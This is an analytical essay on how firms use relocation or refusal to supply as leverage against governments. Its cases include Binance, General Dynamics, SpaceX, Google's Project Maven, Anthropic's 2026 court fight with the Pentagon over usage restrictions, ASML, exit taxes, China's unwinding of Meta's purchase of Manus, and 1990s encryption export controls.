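Relocation gives a firm little leverage over a state that controls its customers or the payment system they use, because the firm can't take either with it. Coinbase could have moved its legal home as easily as Binance did, but it would still have faced almost everything it objected to. Whether the United States would have the same hold over an AI developer abroad depends on how much the developer needs American buyers and what else it needs from the country.

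Moving gave Binance time to grow. The company was a few months old when it left Shanghai or Hong Kong, and it became the world's largest exchange before any large state took action against it, partly because, as Zhao said, its Chinese rivals were busy adapting to the crackdown. States would be unlikely to overlook a bigger, better-known company for six years, as they did Binance.

A firm that can move also has something to offer states that do not yet host it. Zhao said in 2018 that governments typically invited Binance, and they still do. In November 2026 the central bank of Gelephu, a new city in Bhutan, gave Binance preliminary approval for what Emirates 24|7's *Binance gets preliminary approval to establish Asia hub in Bhutan* (2026) calls an Asia hub. Bhutan can offer Binance a licence, low taxes and a welcome, but with fewer than a million people it cannot replace the customers Binance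 risks losing in Europe.

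## Refusing to supply: defence contractors and the military customer

Defence contractors seldom threaten to leave the country, because leaving is harder for them than for a firm such as a crypto exchange, which can copy its software abroad in days. A shipyard that builds nuclear submarines, for example, cannot move and has only one lawful customer. Contractors can instead threaten to stop work or turn down the next contract, and the government can respond by withholding money, orders and permission to sell to anyone else. AI developers have recently become military suppliers too, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, fought the Pentagon in two federal courts over the terms for supplying its models.

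### One buyer and a few sellers

Defence procurement is the standard case of mutual hold-up. A contractor builds a dry dock, buys tooling and trains welders for one class of submarine that it could not lawfully sell to most other buyers. The navy pays for years of design work, trains crews and plans its operations around the boats. Several firms may compete for the contract, but once it is awarded, the navy would lose years by starting again with another firm, and the contractor's yard would stand idle without the navy's orders.

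The American government has fewer defence contractors to choose from than it once had. *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, a 2022 Department of Defense review, found that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the government and hire the other suppliers, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. The number of firms supplying tactical missiles fell from 13 to three over the same period. The government had encouraged this consolidation. In 1993, as budgets shrank after the Cold War, the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, warned executives at a Pentagon dinner that many of their companies would not survive, and the department later helped to pay for mergers.

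The standard contract makes it easier for the government to exit than for the contractor. The government can cancel for its own convenience at any time. It must then pay for the work done and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit the contractor expected on the rest. A contractor that stops work without a legal excuse is in default and may owe the government the extra cost of buying elsewhere. This remedy is of little use to the government if no other firm can build the item.

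In March 1978 General Dynamics gave the US Navy notice that it would stop work the following month on the attack submarines it was building at Electric Boat, its shipyard in Connecticut. The yard had won contracts for 18 of them in the early 1970s, and its costs had since run far above the agreed price. The company blamed the Navy's design changes, while the Navy blamed bad management. Only one other American yard could build the submarines, and it had its own dispute with the Navy over costs. General Dynamics postponed the stoppage while the two sides talked, and they settled in June. Of an expected overrun of $843 million, the Navy paid $484 million and the company accepted a loss of $359 million. The Navy made the payment under a 1958 law that lets the government improve a contractor's terms, without getting anything in return, when it thinks national defence requires it.

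The Navy thus paid 57 per cent of an overrun that the company might have had to mostly cover itself under a strict reading of the contracts. Some of the money settled claims that a court might have upheld anyway, so the figure overstates what the threat achieved. General Dynamics still took a heavy loss, presumably because it needed the Navy's next order as much as the Navy needed the submarines.

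### What keeps a contractor from leaving

American law makes it very difficult for a defence contractor that dislikes its government's terms to offer its skills to another government. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, require a licence to export listed weapons and the drawings, software and know-how behind them. Showing a controlled drawing to a foreign colleague in the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". An American engineer who takes a job abroad generally needs approval before helping a foreign company design a weapon, so a missile maker's staff cannot simply resign and rebuild the firm in another country.

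Selling the company to a foreign buyer is also hard. The president can block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. A company under foreign control loses access to classified work unless it accepts arrangements that limit its owner's influence, as the American arm of Britain's BAE Systems has done.

Classified work requires a facility clearance, a relationship-specific asset that is worth almost nothing outside American government work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

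These rules do not oblige anyone to bid for defence work. An owner who wants to leave the business can sell it to another American contractor, as IBM did when it sold its federal systems division to Loral in 1994. But the government then keeps access to the same staff, plant and secrets under the new owner, so it has little reason to make concessions to the old one.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

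Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it ahead of its other work. Officials call such a contract a rated order. The Pentagon places about 300,000 of them a year, and most are routine. Wilfully refusing one is a crime, although the maximum penalty is only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. If obeying makes the company deliver late to other customers, the Act protects it from liability for damages to them.

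The Defense Production Act gives the US government less power over suppliers than its reputation suggests. The government must pay for what it orders, though a supplier may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers. The president can impose an order only on a firm he finds capable of performing it. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. The power to order work excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to stop an engineer from resigning. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

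The Act would most clearly cover an order for a model that an AI developer already sells, with priority over other customers for scarce computing capacity. An order to supply the same model without the developer's usual restrictions would be easier to contest, and no court has decided whether the Act allows one. The developer could argue that the restrictions are part of its regular terms, and that a model retrained to perform tasks it now refuses is a product the developer does not make. The government could reply that the exception for a seller's regular terms is in the Commerce Department's regulations, not in the Act, and that the department can override it.

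### SpaceX and the Dragon spacecraft

In June 2025 SpaceX threatened to withdraw its Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft that routinely carried astronauts to the International Space Station. The government had no ready substitute. Boeing's Starliner capsule had returned from its 2024 test flight without its crew because of thruster problems.

On 5 June, during a public quarrel over a budget bill, President Trump wrote that ending the government contracts of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, would be the easiest way to save money. Musk answered that afternoon that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. A few hours later, a stranger on X advised both men to cool off, and Musk wrote that SpaceX would not decommission Dragon.

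SpaceX could have survived without NASA's money. Two days earlier Musk had put the company's revenue for the year at about $15.5 billion, about $1.1 billion of it from NASA. But retiring Dragon would have breached a contract and put at risk SpaceX's military launches, launch licences and use of government launch sites in Florida and California. Trump's threat was hardly more credible. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them.

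Neither man carried out his threat, but Musk's threat probably made his company easier to replace in the long run. The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials urged other space companies to speed up work on their own vehicles. A state reminded that it depends on one supplier has a reason to pay for a second, even if the second is slower or more expensive.

### Google and Project Maven

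Google's staff drove its refusal to continue work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

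Google gave up little by refusing to renew its Pentagon contract. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, less than 0.01% of its 2017 revenue, although executives had hoped much larger contracts would follow. Google's engineers were also harder to replace than the contract. The Pentagon lost little too, because it passed work to other companies, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, and the programme continued. Google let the contract expire rather than breach it, and the government did not punish the company.

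Google's refusal did not last. In December 2022 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform for AI tools, with Google's Gemini as its first model. By then military work was worth more to Google than when it refused, and its rivals were taking such work.

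### Anthropic and the Pentagon

#### The contract and the two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In July the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling.

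Anthropic's terms gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers had. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Usage policies are common among AI vendors, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

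In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research, Emil Michael, exchanged draft language by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

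On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The order was a commitment in Schelling's sense, because Michael could no longer make an exception for Anthropic without Hegseth visibly backing down.

Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael later wrote that the episode had raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software.

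Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

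Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access requested.

#### The designation and its scope

On the afternoon of 27 February, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

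The formal papers followed on 3 March and were much narrower than the posts. They relied on two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the military code, which Congress first enacted in 2010, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and challenges to orders under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March.

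| Measure | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Blocked by the court in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by the same court; the government concedes that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252, March | Supplying national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Set aside on 27 August |
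| Designation under the 2018 Act, March | Using Claude in Pentagon work that the Act covers, including work by contractors | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

According to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, the surviving designation bars Claude only from Pentagon work on covered systems. A company that makes engines for the Air Force may therefore still use Claude in its accounts department. Many customers learned this late, and more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it before the first court order in late March.

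#### Whether a vendor may limit lawful military use

The Pentagon argues that Congress, the president and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that nobody elected Anthropic to add further limits. If every supplier attached its own conditions, commanders would have to check each plan against private contracts as well as the law, and the meaning of a term such as "mass surveillance" might be disputed during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a similar argument. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but he thinks the military cannot tolerate the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control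 over lawful uses of critical software.

Michael added that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic replied that it could not. It hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor runs on systems Anthropic cannot access. It cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and it has no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions. By August the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had such access. Officials still worried about future versions, because Anthropic decides how to train them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. This reduces the risk, but tests may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

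Anthropic's broader reply is that allowing any lawful use restricts the government less than it seems to. The executive branch usually decides first what the law permits, often in secret, and much surveillance law was written before anyone could easily analyse millions of people's records. With autonomous weapons, a model may be unable to do safely what the law allows, and the developer may know more than the buyer about how its model fails. This argument is strongest on reliability, where Anthropic has expertise, because the company has no special authority on the proper limits of surveillance.

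Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. If Hegseth had let the agreement lapse, the dispute would have ended much as Google's did in 2018. The courts had to decide whether the government could go further and exclude a company from other firms' contracts because it refused a contract term.

#### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked all the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it publicly, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. She also relied on the government's own conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed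 the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the court weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

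In the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 Act to cover any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the argument that Anthropic has no switch to turn Claude off by saying that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also raised the possibility that constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail.

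Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the Act requires deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings disagree about why the government acted, though they do not directly contradict each other on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had no quarrel with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's voice, its public argument with the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the government was responding to a refusal to supply on the terms it wanted. The difference matters to any firm that negotiates with the state, because the Constitution protects public criticism much more strongly than a bargaining position. The timing supports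 Lin, since the two prohibitions had been in place for about two years without any official calling them a security risk. But Hegseth had made his demand a general rule in January, and Anthropic was resisting it, so the refusal alone could have led to some penalty.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take it because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been waiting on the outcome in Washington.

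#### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon depended on Claude more than it publicly admitted. Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it, and Hegseth required the company to keep supplying it in the meantime. The Pentagon would hardly have demanded six more months of service from a company it had just called a threat if it could easily do without the product. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Trade associations told the court that some contractors had built Claude into their own products and had to consider redesigning them.

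Other evidence suggests that Claude was replaceable. OpenAI was ready to sell immediately. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These cases are weak evidence of how hard it would be to replace Claude in military operations, because civilian office work is probably easier to move than classified military work, where each new model needs approval. For most purposes the Pentagon faced months of disruption, whereas finding another builder of nuclear submarines would take years.

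Anthropic did not depend on the $200 million agreement, which would have brought in at most $100 million a year. But the company told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from its ability to frighten other customers, who had contracts of their own to protect.

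The cost has probably been lower than the company feared. Reuters reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business, but that is a litigant's estimate. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. Government lawyers, however, told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended and that its valuation had risen. Lin attributed this to her own injunction, which had restored the earlier position within a month. Without it, more contractors might have dropped Claude to be safe. In October Anthropic still warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

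Anthropic had little power to hurt the Pentagon quickly. General Dynamics could stop work on half-built submarines, but Anthropic could not stop a model that was already running on military systems. To defend itself in court, it had to prove that it had no hidden switch, which also showed that its refusal would cause no sudden harm. It could withhold only the next model. That still mattered because models age quickly, and the D.C. Circuit relied on the same fact when it ruled against the company.

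The government's actions in April show how much it valued Anthropic's next model. Officials sought the model while government lawyers defended the decision to exclude the company as a security risk. On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme to use the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei had what the company called productive talks with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos. The White House budget office was also preparing rules that would let other agencies use it.

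Anthropic had enough leverage to keep talking to the government, but not enough to get the designation withdrawn. Foreign governments courted the company during the dispute, but a better offer abroad would not have protected its sales to American contractors. It kept its two prohibitions by accepting the loss of Pentagon business and relying on the courts to limit the damage to its other business.

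Other suppliers have reason to be more cautious than Google was in 2018, when it could turn down a renewal and lose only the contract. While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a vendor that insists on a restriction in a Pentagon contract also risks exclusion from other contractors' defence work. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. Large defence contractors could seldom absorb such a loss, so the vendors best able to refuse are those that sell mostly to civilians and have few customers with military contracts.

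## How home states keep firms: payment, prohibition and seizure

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms because the company remained under US jurisdiction. A home state that fears losing a firm can pay it to stay, impose prohibitions that make leaving less valuable, or seize the firm so that its managers no longer decide whether it leaves.

Suppose a firm could earn 50 a year at home and 60 abroad. The state can keep it by paying a subsidy of more than 10 a year, or by imposing a tax or rule that would cost the firm more than 10 a year if it left. A government short of money will tend to prefer the penalty, because the firm bears the cost instead of taxpayers. But a subsidy may attract other firms, while a penalty for leaving gives them a reason not to come.

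### The Dutch package for ASML

ASML, based in Veldhoven near Eindhoven, is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In late 2023 the Dutch parliament voted to cut a tax break for skilled foreign workers and to tax share buybacks, and an anti-immigration party won the November election. About 40 per cent of ASML's employees in the Netherlands came from abroad. In January 2024 its chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned that if the company could not get the people it needed in the Netherlands, it would go somewhere it could grow. In March the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that ministers had begun a confidential effort, Operation Beethoven, to stop ASML from expanding or moving abroad, with France as a possible destination.

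On 28 March the government announced a €2.5 billion package for the Eindhoven region, with contributions from local authorities. It covered housing, roads, public transport, the electricity grid and technical education. Ministers wrote that they assumed ASML would keep investing in the Netherlands and keep its legal, tax and actual headquarters there. In April ASML and the city of Eindhoven signed a letter of intent for a new site with room for 20,000 employees. Later that year a new government dropped the tax on buybacks before it took effect and reversed most of the cut to the tax break.

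ASML could credibly threaten to put its next buildings elsewhere because it already had sites in the United States and Asia. In public it talked mainly about where it would grow. A threat to move the whole company would have been much weaker, because ASML assembles its most advanced machines in Veldhoven, many of its suppliers are nearby, and a long interruption would have hurt every large chipmaker it sells to.

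Dutch ministers also remembered two recent departures. In 2017 the government had planned to abolish a tax on dividends, at a cost of nearly €2 billion a year, partly to persuade the consumer goods company Unilever to put its single headquarters in Rotterdam. Unilever dropped the Rotterdam move in 2018 after British shareholders objected, and the government then dropped the tax cut. Unilever chose London in 2020, and Shell followed in 2021. Both companies could move their legal homes with little disruption to their factories and refineries, so they were harder to keep than ASML, but the Netherlands also lost less from their departures than it would have lost from ASML's.

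The €2.5 billion was a small sum for ASML. Spread over six years, it comes to about €420 million a year, some 5 per cent of the company's 2023 profit of €7.8 billion, and none of it was paid directly to ASML. But ASML had complained of a shortage of workers, homes and power connections, which it could not easily buy for itself. This form of payment also protected the state in case ASML was bluffing. ASML benefits from Eindhoven's new houses and railway station only if it stays, and the city would keep them even if the company had never meant to leave. Texas, by contrast, got nothing for the tax breaks it gave to firms that would have come anyway.

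### Taxes on leaving

An exit tax makes a departing company pay tax on the rise in value of its assets, even though it has not sold them. European Union law has required every member state to have one since 2020. Suppose a company's software is valued at almost nothing in its accounts but would sell for €1 billion. If the company moves its tax residence abroad and the rate is 25 per cent, it owes about €250 million. A company that moves to another EU country may pay in instalments over five years.

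Such a tax falls most heavily on successful technology firms, because their software and patents may be worth far more than they cost. It also encourages founders to leave early, since a start-up that moves before it has a product owes almost nothing. The state then loses the firm before anyone knows how successful it might be.

An exit tax may do little to keep a firm from leaving while parliament is still debating it. In July 2020, after Unilever had announced its move to London, a Dutch opposition party introduced an exit tax bill that Unilever estimated would cost it about €11 billion. Unilever said it would not go ahead with the move if the bill became law. It completed the move that November, when parliament had still not passed the bill.

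The United States has concentrated on inversions, in which an American company merges with a smaller foreign one and puts the group under a foreign parent. The managers, staff and customers usually stay where they were. Under a 2004 law, if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new parent, the tax authorities treat the parent as American. If they own between 60 and 80 per cent, the parent counts as foreign but loses some of the tax advantages. Groups that do much of their business in the new country are exempt, and the Treasury later defined this as having at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income there.

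Companies responded by looking for foreign partners large enough to keep their own shareholders' stake in the merged company below the limits. In 2015 the drug company Pfizer agreed to a $160 billion merger with Allergan, which was based in Ireland and had grown by buying American companies with its own shares. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would not count shares issued for such purchases in the previous three years. This reduced Allergan's size for the calculation and pushed the stake of Pfizer's shareholders above a limit. The companies called off the merger two days later.

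In 2017 Congress also made staying more attractive by cutting the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent, and inversions became rare. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from the anti-inversion rules and how much from the lower rate. The rules protected only tax revenue and did not stop American companies from building their next factory or laboratory abroad.

### Manus: a sale undone after the firm had moved

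#### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

China acted against Manus after the company had already moved its headquarters abroad, so the case tests the reach of a home state's power. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or screening job applications with little supervision. A Beijing company with a subsidiary in Wuhan launched it in March 2025. The founders and investors held the Beijing company through companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands, according to *The Compliance Of The Meta-Manus Transaction* (Peng, 2026). This arrangement was ordinary, since Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also have parent companies in the Cayman Islands.

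American policy gave the founders a reason to leave. US rules largely barred investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury was reportedly examining a funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. Caixin Global's *Meta Acquires Chinese-Founded AI Agent Startup Manus* (2025) reports that Benchmark led a round in April 2025 that valued the start-up at about $500 million. Gordon (2026) points out in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a Singaporean company might also have found it easier to get Nvidia's advanced chips.

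Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in June 2025. It took 40 core engineers from a staff of 120 and laid off the rest, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026). Peng describes a gradual move in which the core business at first stayed in Beijing, and the group then transferred important staff and technology abroad until the Chinese companies had only secondary work left.

On 29 December 2025 Meta bought Manus for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Manus had said that month that its subscriptions were bringing in $100 million a year (Fortune, 2025). Meta promised that no Chinese investor would keep a stake and that Manus would close its operations in China. In January the Chinese commerce ministry announced a review. According to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), the review was to cover the rules on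 export controls, trade in technology and outbound investment.

Two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, lived in Singapore. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned them to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of its foreign investment rules. Officials then told them they could not leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within China.

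On 27 April the commission published a one-line order prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the order gave no reasons and did not name Meta, which said the purchase had complied fully with the law. Observers doubted that the order could work, since Manus's staff had already joined Meta's AI team and its investors had been paid. It was also unclear whether China could block the purchase of a company no longer based there, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing*.

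Meta complied anyway. From the start of June, it cut Manus off from its internal data and told its own employees not to start new work on the platform, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Former investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, eventually bought it for $2 billion, according to *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (Caixin Global, 2026). Tencent took over the stake Benchmark had held before Meta bought the company and became the largest shareholder.

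Manus announced its separation from Meta on 11 August. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told some users that it would delete all data they had generated since the day Meta bought the company, citing regulatory requirements in certain jurisdictions. It said they could back up the data and restore it afterwards. By early September the founders were running Manus as an independent company again.

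#### What gave Beijing its hold

China had the strongest hold over people. Xiao and Ji had moved their work to Singapore but still travelled to Beijing when officials summoned them, and the government could then keep them there. Chinese law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if they judge that the departure may harm national security, and Gordon notes that Beijing routinely does this to people who may face investigation. An exit ban on a founder can therefore pressure a company the state has no direct authority over. This works only once, because other founders now know what a summons may mean, and those who have moved abroad have a reason to stay there and bring their families.

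The Chinese government could also put pressure on investors with ties to China. Tencent is one of the country's largest companies, and HSG and ZhenFund have long invested in Chinese start-ups. All three had taken their profits from the sale, but they could not easily refuse when the government wanted someone to return $2 billion to Meta and take the company back. Benchmark, which had no comparable ties to China, did not take part.

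Meta also had revenue from China to lose. China blocks its social networks, but companies there that sell abroad buy a lot of advertising on them. Meta reported about $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, some 11 per cent of its total and nine times the price of Manus. Nobody has shown that officials threatened this business, but a company in that position would hesitate to ignore an order from Beijing.

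The former Chinese companies gave officials a legal reason to intervene but little practical power, since the companies had lost their core business by December. China's hold on the code was probably weakest, because Manus stores its data in Singapore and the United States, and 40 engineers who know how a program works can rebuild whatever they did not copy. Asia Times argues that Beijing cares where a firm trained its models and engineers and generated its data, wherever it is registered. That describes what officials wanted to keep, but they succeeded by pressuring the people who owned and ran the company.

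The order achieved only part of what a home state might want. Meta and Benchmark have exited, and a Chinese company is the largest shareholder, but Manus's headquarters did not return to Beijing. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), a Reuters report, says Manus has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong share listing in 2027 at the earliest.

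#### The legal basis

The order referred only to Chinese laws and regulations in general, but the office that issued it runs the security review of foreign investment under measures China adopted in December 2020. The measures cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Issues Rules Governing National Security Reviews of Foreign Investment* (2020). Reed Smith's *Chinese government issues measures on national security review* (2020) says the office can force an investor to sell its shares or assets, or otherwise reverse the investment.

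Meta could object that it had invested in Singapore. Peng, whose firm is based in Beijing, answers that regulators look at the substance of a deal. If a Chinese company moves its technology and team to an affiliate abroad and a foreigner then buys the affiliate, Peng says, regulators treat both steps as one transaction, even if the founders controlled both companies at the time of the transfer. This is a plausible defence of the order, but the commission has not published its reasoning. The argument also has no obvious limit, because nearly every company founded in China once had its team and technology there.

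China has since adopted a broader State Council regulation on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, it provides for security reviews of outbound investments and of later sales of the assets involved. It also forbids investors to move restricted technology abroad without permission by posting engineers there, training people overseas or giving remote technical guidance, so it covers knowledge, as the American deemed export rule does. The regulation was on the State Council's agenda for 2025 before Manus was sold to Meta, though some observers think the Manus case hastened it.

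#### The effect on other founders

In response to the order, the Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai considered replacing their foreign parent companies with ones registered in China, and StepFun began to dissolve its foreign structure, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. The change takes six to twelve months and may make it harder to raise money from foreign investors. The companies were also responding to a signal from China's securities regulator that companies based abroad could find it harder to win approval for a share listing. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that Beijing warned AI founders in March against transferring talent, and that another start-up, MicoMind, then distanced itself from American business.

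Other founders may draw the opposite lesson. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026), expects any AI start-up founded in China to face intense scrutiny if it tries to sell itself to an American buyer, wherever it is registered. Founders who hope for such a sale would therefore be safest starting the company outside China. Gordon suggests that founders may start in Singapore or the United States, and DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* describes the affair as speeding up departures. Both reactions make sense, because a company with a large team in China has little choice but to satisfy Beijing, while a graduate student with an idea can still leave. China cannot count the companies that founders decide not to start there, though it can observe those that return.

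### American encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States once tried to keep a technology at home without restricting the people who owned it. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice they could sell ordinary software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Netscape therefore sold a web browser with 128-bit keys at home and a version with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

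Strong encryption spread beyond the United States despite export controls, because the mathematics was public and programs are easy to copy. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. The controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program.

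American companies also arranged for foreigners to write encryption software that they could not export themselves. They had to be careful, because the rules restricted technical help from Americans as well as shipments. In 1997 the computer maker Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a stake. In January 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading encryption firm, opened a subsidiary in Australia and staffed it with two local programmers who had already written a free encryption library. Both companies kept their headquarters where they were but shifted the development of one product abroad, along with some of the jobs and expertise that the controls were meant to keep under American influence.

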